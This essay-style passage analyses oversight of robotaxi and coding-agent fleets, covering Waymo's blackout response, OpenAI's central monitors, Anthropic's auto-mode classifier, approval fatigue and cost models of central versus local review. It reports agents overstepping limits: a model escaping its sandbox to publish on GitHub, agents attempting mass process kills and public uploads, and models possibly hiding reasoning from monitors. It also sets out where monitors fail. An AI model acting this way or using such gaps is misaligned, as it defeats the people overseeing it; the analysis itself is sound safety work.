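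Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it has relative to its whole fleet, or when it would be able to respond faster. It had published approximate numbers of helpers and cars two weeks earlier, but its letter to Markey treated operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had also refused in January to give regulators the number of stops, citing trade secrets, though it released that number three weeks after refusing. The missing durations matter more, because the total counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one.

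### Staffing, regulation or an outdated rule

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as cars started having trouble. It did so about 55 minutes after the surge began. Its representatives said they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

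The hotline is the best evidence for Koopman's view. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo thus had six months' warning that its hotline could fail, a problem that changing how cars treat dark signals does not address.

Waymo partly blames its problems during the blackout on a cautious rule that the company had outgrown. It introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This fits the queue example, in which the same rule is harmless at 40 requests a minute but causes a backlog at 80.

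Whether Waymo was right to relax the rule depends on how often helpers told a waiting car not to go. If they almost never did, the requests added delay and very little safety. If they often did, letting cars decide alone could reduce traffic jams but cause crashes. Neither Waymo's filing nor its blog post gives this figure. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show whether Waymo was right either, because they may include crossings that a helper had confirmed.

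Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman also favor additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size.

There is a good economic argument for some regulation. A robotaxi company pays for spare operators all year, while patients, bus passengers and firefighters bear much of the harm when it has too few. But requiring a fixed number of operators per car would be crude. Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile as the software improves, and the number of operators needed on an ordinary day is a poor guide to the number needed in a blackout. Regulators could instead test how quickly a company answers during a simulated surge.

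### Rules and incidents since the blackout

California adopted part of this approach in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The state can also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The 30-second deadline applies only to calls from first responders, so a company could meet it and still have a long queue of requests from cars at dark traffic signals.

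Companies must now also report when a car gets stuck in traffic and needs someone to drive or retrieve it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that these reports must state whether several of the company's cars were stuck at the same time. This will let regulators distinguish a common shock from unrelated breakdowns.

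Several shocks in 2026 each affected many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery power during holiday gridlock in July and blocked traffic for hours. Remote helpers could not have recharged the cars, however many were on duty.

Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can need help at once, but a company can reduce its fleet in advance only if it can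 forecast the shock.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways that same month after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Shorter queues for remote help would not necessarily prevent such errors, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one does not detect that it needs help.

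## Deployed fleets: coding agents, central monitors and their users

Waymo's helpers learn of trouble only when a car requests help. By March 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had one central monitor checking 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, whether or not an agent or its user had requested help. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful language models at the time. It had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It mostly found agents that tried too readily to get around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or of scheming, in which a model secretly works towards a goal of its own.

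A monitor can read 99.9% of the traffic and still catch a smaller share of the problems. Suppose it recognises nine in ten of the bad sessions it reads. Out of 1,000 bad sessions, it would miss about 100 that it read and about one that it never read. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had raised on their own, and others. This shows only that the monitor catches at least what employees report, which is limited to the problems they notice and think worth reporting.

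A monitor from the same model family as the agents may miss the same problems they do. OpenAI reduces this risk by having several monitors, some of them older models, read each record.

### What a review half an hour later can prevent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long turns last in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. If OpenAI's agents work at a similar pace, a reviewer who receives a case after 30 minutes will nearly always find that the agent has finished that turn and perhaps several more.

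The reviewer can still limit damage that grows with time. Suppose an agent publishes a password by mistake, and each minute there is a 1% chance that an outsider finds and uses it. If the reviewer cancels the password after 30 minutes, there is a 26% chance that an outsider has already used it. If the chance is 10% a minute, that figure is 96%, so the review prevents almost nothing.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which even a quick correction came too late. During an internal test, a model found a better way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on took submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published its method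 on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This disclosure did little harm, but a leak of customer data would have been just as hard to reverse.

Only a check that acts before the command runs can prevent losses like these. Anthropic gives three examples from its own offices. In one, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public site instead. The automated check in Claude Code blocked both actions. If they had gone through, a reviewer half an hour later could have restarted the training jobs but could not have made the report secret again.

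OpenAI doesn't rely on late review alone either. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside restricted environments and safeguards that block actions. Developers can also use late review to study failures and correct the next model, and a delay of a day would hardly matter for that. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use as one of its ways to measure how models behave.

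### Following the whole task

OpenAI had designed the model that published its results to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The company's tests before deployment had not revealed the problem, so OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and changed its monitoring before restoring limited access.

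The old safeguards mostly judged one action at a time. A long task can consist of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something the user would never have approved. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of odd step is twice as common in harmful tasks as in harmless ones. One such step raises the chance that the task is harmful to about 1 in 5,000, and a monitor that looks at each step separately never reaches a higher estimate. Ten such steps together raise the chance to about 9%, if each is independent evidence.

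The new monitor reviews the whole task as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then looks at what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is a form of management by exception in which the person closest to the work no longer has to notice the exception. The user still makes the decision that depends on local knowledge, because they know what they asked for.

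Evidence takes time to accumulate, though. If the monitor pauses after two odd steps, it will stop many harmless tasks, and if it waits for ten, the agent will have taken eight more steps. Wang and colleagues found a long gap between fault and failure, so it is often safe for a monitor to wait, unless the third step deletes something.

If nobody is there to end a pause, a false alarm at midnight can also stop work for the rest of the night. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it has not said how often the monitor pauses a session or how often users choose to continue.

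OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be minor. However, one missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out. Because that outcome was partly luck, the low severity of the misses may make the monitor look better than it is. OpenAI also saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the first several weeks after restoring access, but that is a short period with few users, and OpenAI would not have counted any evasion that the monitor failed to detect.

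### Four layers and a human response

By October 2026 the single monitor had become a sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers:

- activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations instead of its text
- a model that reviews the agent's work
- an agent that investigates
- an automated investigation

Human responders come last, and their job is to intervene before an incident escalates.

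Layers like these save human attention. If the first layer passes on 2% of 100,000 sessions and the second passes on 5% of those, only 100 sessions are left for slower methods. But each layer examines only what the previous one passed on, so later layers can't catch a problem that an earlier one missed. If each of four layers passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, only 81% get through all four. A company therefore needs to test the whole sequence as well as each layer. OpenAI runs tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

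METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has also tested OpenAI's monitoring from outside. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they do. If a developer penalised a model in training for every thought that the monitor flagged, the model might learn to leave such thoughts out of its text and behave just as badly, so the centre would know less than before. Retail headquarters doesn't have this problem, because reading sales figures doesn't change them.

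### What users do with their authority

The person who gives a coding agent its task is usually also its local overseer. Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. According to figures from August 2026, users approved 97% of these requests.

That number alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are a clearer sign that many had grown tired of being asked for permission. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

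People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

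The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Many interruptions are about getting the work done, and the rate doesn't show how often users catch something dangerous. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who try the product and leave, so the figures don't show that experience itself changes users.

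Agents also consult people. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were requests for approval. These questions give the agent local knowledge when it needs it, but an agent that is wrong and confident won't ask.

### Why Anthropic moved approvals to a classifier

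Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* identifies *approval fatigue* as the problem. People approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Users who wanted fewer questions could either run the agent in a restricted environment, which took work to set up and blocked some useful tasks, or turn off the permission checks altogether. Anthropic added a third option, a classifier that decides in the user's place.

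Most actions never reach the classifier. An agent can always read files and edit files inside the project, since users can inspect and undo those edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. The classifier checks all other actions in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower stage checks the action again using explicit reasoning.

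| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless ones. The classifier with both stages would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. By using both stages, Anthropic lets through about one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 false alarms, each of which might have pushed a user towards turning the checks off.

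The 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. It lacked local knowledge of what the user wanted. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some work has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion.

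Anthropic tries to supply some of that knowledge through settings. The core instructions are the same for everyone, but each organisation can specify which systems it trusts and what to block or allow. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, control returns to the user. This may not add much protection. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them (5%), compared with 15% of those the classifier blocked. Because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89% to 90%.

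A person who knows the system and reads every command may well do better than these testers. Anthropic warns that the classifier is not a replacement for careful human review where mistakes would be very serious.

### Asking less often

Asking a person to approve more actions can make a fleet less safe if that person's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compared two guards that decide which actions a person should review. It found that the guard that asked more often had the worse outcome, because its questions about routine actions used up the attention needed for the dangerous action.

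The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and one of them is dangerous. If it asks the user about all 100, and the dangerous action is equally likely to come anywhere, the user catches it about 11% of the time. If it asks only about the ten actions that look riskiest, and these include the dangerous one nine times in ten, the user catches it about 15% of the time. Both rates are poor, but the second is better and requires only a tenth as many questions.

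A company could require approval only for actions it can't undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions by its business customers were irreversible. If the 300 agents in the earlier example each took 200 actions a day, about 480 would be irreversible, or 48 for each department supervisor. At a minute each, reviewing them would take a supervisor less than an hour a day. But Claude classified the actions, and it counted ones like emailing a customer as irreversible. A company would still have to decide which irreversible actions matter enough to need approval.

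The way people are asked to approve an action also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two kinds of human check on Amazon's agent platform. In simple cases, a person confirms the proposed action. In others, the person takes back control and can change the details or add information before the action runs. The second kind makes it harder to approve an action without reading it.

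### How overseers lose skill

Mitchell and colleagues describe a decline in overseers' abilities that is more than tiredness. They trace it to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents for much of this. An agent produces long records of reasoning, commands and plans faster than anyone can follow, in a form better suited to the system than to the reader. Its user has to get the work done and oversee the agent at the same time, which gives the user a reason to approve what it does. They therefore recommend that the person who oversees an agent not be the one who benefits from its output.

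An overseer's fatigue and declining skill may also make the agents worse through training. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the next version of the agent will write even smoother plans, and its overseers will examine them even less.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from essay writing with AI and from developers' own descriptions of their work. They doubt that people will learn to work with agents as they learned to use search engines, because agents take actions, whereas search engines return results for the user to judge. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

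If they are right, local supervisors can lose skill as they use agents. In the earlier model with no interaction and ρ = 0.9, a rise in the supervisors' error variance from 0.1σ² to 0.3σ² lengthens the break-even delay from 0.5 days to 1.7 days. The case for a slow central office would therefore grow stronger just because supervisors had used agents for a long time. But the people at the centre who read a monitor's alerts can lose skill in the same way.

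*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this decline can begin unnoticed, well before anything fails. One way to detect it is to plant known errors in agents' work and count how many each overseer catches. Twenty planted errors per overseer would be just about enough to tell one who catches 80% from one who catches half. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that an overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results for other purposes.

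### Agents waiting for people

Local oversight can be slow too, if one person has too many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Managing agents took up 22% of employees' interactive sessions, up from 10%.

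So much waiting can arise when one user supervises too many agents. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of its user's attention. One person can keep three such agents going without a queue. With ten agents, a full round of attention takes 50 minutes, so each agent works for ten of those minutes and waits for its user the other 80% of the time. The ten agents together produce no more than three would. To run all ten without a queue, the user would have to spend just over one minute on each agent per round instead of five.

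Nobody could read everything these agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the report's estimates of how long one person would need to read the output of a week's agent use:

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
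| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it. So Anthropic's engineering department has no supervisor who sees everything at once, as the department supervisor does in the theory of teams. Local overseers there work from a sample, much as a central office does, though they may know better which part to read.

Agents don't help much with that choice. One engineer complained that they present trivial and urgent requests with the same level of concern. Some employees have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests, in effect a small central overseer for one person's fleet. Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm if its task isn't urgent, and the 80% waiting time may include sessions that people simply left open.

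### Two companies' accounts of themselves

Almost all of these figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the agents they describe. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers question the motives and framing of the workforce report, which Anthropic published as it prepared to list on the stock market. Claims that agents have raised output therefore deserve particular caution. The admissions that OpenAI had to pause a model and that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions are easier to believe, because neither helps the companies sell their agents.

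The accounts show that a company can run a central monitor over nearly all of its coding traffic, and that users asked to approve every step stop paying attention. They don't show whether central or local oversight prevents more harm. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports counts only what each detected. Anthropic's test had people and a classifier judge the same commands, but the people were hired testers, the commands never ran, and both decided immediately, so delay played no part.

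OpenAI could make the missing comparison between central and local oversight using the pauses its monitor already triggers. When the monitor stops a session, the company could choose at random whether the user or a central reviewer decides if the model may continue. It would record how long each decision took, and a second group of reviewers, unaware of who had decided, would later judge whether the decision was right. This would give the error rate and delay of both kinds of oversight on the same fleet, but only for cases the monitor flags, so OpenAI would also need to pause some unflagged sessions at random.

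## Worked comparison: one fleet under central, local and combined oversight

No study has measured both skill and delay on the same fleet. A calculation can compare the two, but its numbers are hypothetical except where they come from a named source.

In the company with 300 coding agents, an agent occasionally causes an incident, such as a faulty change that corrupts customer records. The harm grows by one unit a minute until someone stops it, and an incident that nobody catches runs for 240 minutes. A central monitor catches 90% of incidents after 30 minutes, the time within which OpenAI sent serious cases to human reviewers. Department supervisors act after two minutes. In half of the departments they are skilled and catch 80% of incidents, and in the other half they catch 30%. Incidents are equally common in both halves.

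An overseer who catches a share p of incidents after t minutes leaves an expected harm per incident of

p · t + (1 − p) · 240.

| Oversight | Harm from caught incidents | Harm from missed incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor | 27 | 24 | 51 |
| Skilled local supervisors | 1.6 | 48 | 49.6 |
| Unskilled local supervisors | 0.6 | 168 | 168.6 |
| Local supervisors everywhere | 1.1 | 108 | 109.1 |

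The skilled supervisors act 15 times as fast as the monitor but do only slightly better, because they miss twice as many incidents. For the monitor, catching one more incident in a hundred saves 2.1 units per incident on average, while acting a minute sooner saves 0.9. Catching that extra incident therefore saves as much as acting about 2.3 minutes sooner.

### How late the monitor can be

If the monitor acts after d minutes, the expected harm is 0.9d + 24. Setting this equal to the harm H under local oversight gives the break-even delay:

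d = (H − 24) / 0.9

The monitor matches skilled supervisors at a delay of about 28 minutes, the mixed group at 95 and unskilled supervisors at 161. Delay adds to losses here because the incident continues in the meantime, whereas the earlier formula for stale information measured the loss from acting on old records. A slow central office can incur both kinds of loss.

These break-even delays depend heavily on how long a missed incident lasts. If customer complaints end every missed incident after 60 minutes, the break-even delay falls to about 8 minutes against skilled supervisors and 25 minutes against the mixed group. Using local supervisors everywhere would then work better than using the monitor with a 30-minute delay.

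### Splitting the fleet or adding a second layer

The company could leave skilled supervisors in charge of their departments and have the monitor oversee the other departments, much as Aguirregabiria and Guiton proposed for Ontario's stores. The expected harm would then be 50.3, only slightly less than the 51 under central oversight alone.

Splitting the fleet is also risky if the company can't tell who is skilled. Leaving a department to a skilled supervisor saves 1.4 units per incident, but leaving it to an unskilled one loses 117.6. The company should leave a department to its supervisor only if it is about 99% sure that the supervisor is skilled. If the monitor took 60 minutes instead of 30, 76% would be enough.

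Alternatively, every department could have a local supervisor, with the monitor as a backup. If the supervisor and the monitor miss incidents independently, a skilled department's expected harm is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 51, or 11.8. An unskilled department's is 36.3, so the average is 24.1, less than half the harm under the monitor alone. The company doesn't need to know which supervisors are skilled to get this result.

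The gain is smaller if the two layers miss the same incidents. In the worst case, the supervisor has also missed every incident that the monitor misses.

| Arrangement | Skilled departments | Unskilled departments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor alone | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Split by skill | 49.6 | 51 | 50.3 |
| Both layers, independent misses | 11.8 | 36.3 | 24.1 |
| Both layers, greatest possible overlap | 28.6 | 42.6 | 35.6 |

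Overlapping misses do the most harm in departments with skilled supervisors. There, the supervisor and the monitor together miss 2% of incidents if their misses are independent, but 10% if their misses overlap completely.

### How much misses overlap in practice

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Using different reviewers helped, but much less than it would have if their misses had been independent. In that case, multiplying the miss rates of the 11 listed systems shows that all of them would have missed far less than one error on average, but they all missed seven. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

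In all seven, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A reviewer that sees only the finished work can easily overlook what is missing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that without a separate statement of what code should do, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A department supervisor who knows what the agent was supposed to build could therefore catch errors that a second model reading the same code would miss.

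Buying a better monitor may not reduce the overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that related models, and more accurate ones, are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That measure doesn't show how often both are wrong, so a company would still have to count joint misses in its own fleet.

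A second layer may also check less carefully because the first has already removed most errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts containing financial figures and could look up the original numbers. When told, truthfully, that only 2% of drafts contained an error, it looked up nothing in about three quarters of cases. If the monitor in the example reacted similarly and its catch rate fell below about 61%, the two layers together would do worse than an attentive monitor alone.

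### False alarms and the cost of two layers

Adding a local supervisor in front of the monitor saves 39.2 units per incident in a skilled department and 14.7 in an unskilled one, if the supervisor's misses are independent of the monitor's. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the savings fall to 22.4 and 8.4. The supervisor is worth adding only if it costs less per incident than it saves.

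False alarms can easily cost more, because harmless tasks far outnumber incidents. If one task in 1,000 leads to an incident and supervisors wrongly stop 1% of harmless tasks, there are about ten false alarms per incident. If each wastes work worth two units, they cost 20 units per incident. In an unskilled department, this is more than the supervisor saves, even before counting the supervisor's pay.

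With these numbers, the company should put the monitor over every department but give only skilled supervisors the power to stop agents. If misses are independent, this arrangement has an average cost of 41.4 units, compared with 44.1 for two layers in every department and 51 for the monitor alone. If misses overlap as much as possible, it costs 49.8, while two layers in every department cost 55.6, which is more than the 51 for the monitor alone. The monitor's own false alarms would add roughly the same amount to each figure.

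The company could avoid most false alarms by stopping an agent only when the supervisor and the monitor both flag it. But even if the supervisor is skilled and the two miss incidents independently, this would catch only 72% of incidents.

### Harm in the first minute

So far we have assumed that harm grows steadily, which fits a slowly spreading fault but not a deleted database. Suppose that 10% of incidents also do 200 units of damage in the first minute. This adds an average of 20 units per incident under every arrangement, because the supervisor, who acts after two minutes, and the monitor, which acts after 30, are both too late to prevent it.

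A check before the action could prevent it. If the check blocks 80% of these incidents, it saves at least 16 units per incident. Spread over 1,000 tasks, that is 0.016 units per task, about the harm a running incident does in one second. Only a very light automated check would add so small a burden. If only one task in 20 contains an irreversible step and the company checks only those, each check can be 20 times as burdensome and still be worthwhile.

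Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to check agents as they work. Developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and reviewers who see only its output will miss some errors.

The calculation also assumes that catching an incident ends it, but in the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, noticing a problem never fully removed the underlying error. If one in ten of the central monitor's catches fails to end the incident, which then runs its full length, the expected harm under central oversight rises from 51 to 69.9.

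### Where to send limited attention

A monitor may flag far more cases than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50. Automated filters and summaries help decide which ones people review. At this scale, the monitor's catch rate matters less than whether the right cases reach someone who can act.

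Robotics researchers studied this problem before companies had large fleets of coding agents. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 robots that shared ten human supervisors. Their best method sent help first to robots that were stuck, then to those unsure what to do, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. With this method, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as with the other methods tested.

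The simulations left out both unequal overseers and delay, because the supervisors were computer programs of equal skill that could switch between robots instantly. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the method had only a small advantage. One reason may be that people sometimes choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a robot that learns from them can be unsure without needing help.

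*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies when a weak agent should hand its task to a strong one. A small model starts each computer task, and software compares its internal state with its states during past successes and failures. If the current state is too similar to those from failures, Anthropic's larger model Claude Opus 5 takes over. With one small model, this method succeeded on 73.7% of tasks at $0.41 each, while using Opus 5 throughout succeeded on 72.9% at $0.51. Handing over tasks at random, at the same cost as LEASH, gave a success rate about nine percentage points lower than LEASH's.

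After a handover, the small model watches the large one and can make it reconsider an action. Adding this step raised the success rate from 67.9% to 73.7%, or about 15 more tasks. But only about five of the extra successes came from tasks where the small model had intervened, so much of the gain may be due to chance. There is therefore much less evidence that a weak overseer can improve a stronger agent than there is for choosing well when to hand over.

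An agent's chance of failing also doesn't fully show where help is worth sending, because some tasks are too hard for the strong agent too. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix them, how much harm an error would do and how much review costs. But in the paper's own test, with enough time to review 20% of cases, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one of two measures.

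*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a rule for an individual case. If a review costs r, an error costs e and the reviewer is always right, an agent should act alone only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 − r/e. If an error costs 240 units and a review costs 12, the threshold is 95%. The rule works only if the agent judges its own accuracy well.

### The cheapest oversight that meets a target

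A company can also set a reliability target for its agents and look for the cheapest oversight that meets it. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller to choose between a cheap model's answer, an expensive model's answer and another round of work. The controller met its reliability target at up to 30% lower cost than other methods. However, the guarantee covers a set of possible answers, so it is weaker for a company that needs a single decision. It also holds only when one of the available choices leads to the right answer.

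*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to human review. It tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers with confidence below a chosen threshold would go to clinicians. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% reliability, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

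Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases they reviewed right, but no clinicians reviewed these answers, and the cases sent to them may be unusually hard. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still pass if reviewers were right 67.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. An agent that can identify its own weak answers can therefore make up for less skilled reviewers.

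If the company doesn't yet know which agents are reliable, it can find out as it reviews their work. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that shifts human checks towards the tasks where they seem to help most. The method was as accurate as dividing checks evenly, with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison but only 4.5% fewer in another.

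### Testing supervisors before giving them authority

All of this is easier if the company knows how skilled its supervisors are. It can find out by planting errors among sound work, as it would to detect declining skill. In this example, 20 planted errors per supervisor would easily reveal the gap. But when the monitor acts after 30 minutes, a supervisor must catch at least 79% of errors to do better alone, and reliably distinguishing a supervisor who catches 80% from one who catches 75% would take hundreds of planted errors.

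The test must also count false alarms, since a supervisor who stops everything catches every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses a standard measure,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Two supervisors who both catch 80% of errors can differ greatly on this measure. One who stops 5% of sound work scores 2.5, while one who stops 40% scores only 1.1.

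Even when a check rejects flawed code, the rejection can be hard to score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in scientific code, and its checks stopped 64. A language model read the reasons for 46 of the rejections and found that two were for something other than the planted defect. Some objections to code with no planted defect also identified real weaknesses, so it would have been unfair to count all such objections as false alarms.

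An overall score can hide large differences between types of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that one reviewing system caught 53.3% of planted numerical errors but only 8.9% of citation errors. A company should therefore plant the errors that would do the most harm in each department. Litvak had to make the planted errors harder after the first set proved too easy, which shows how much a catch rate depends on who writes the test.

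Supervisors may also behave differently in a test than at work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked more when it knew that errors were common, so a test full of planted errors can make a supervisor look more careful than it usually is. Scores can also change quickly with practice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising a coding agent resolved 27.8% of planted defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. A company that assigned authority based on the first-round scores would have underestimated many of them.

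Once both layers are running, the departments' final results no longer show which supervisors are skilled. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this *masking*, meaning that later corrections hide the mistakes of whoever did the work first. In the example, skilled supervisors alone catch 50 percentage points more incidents than unskilled ones. When the monitor also checks for incidents, and its misses are independent of the supervisors' misses, the departments catch 98% and 93%. A manager who saw only those totals might give the weak supervisors more authority, so the company needs to record each supervisor's decision before the monitor corrects it.
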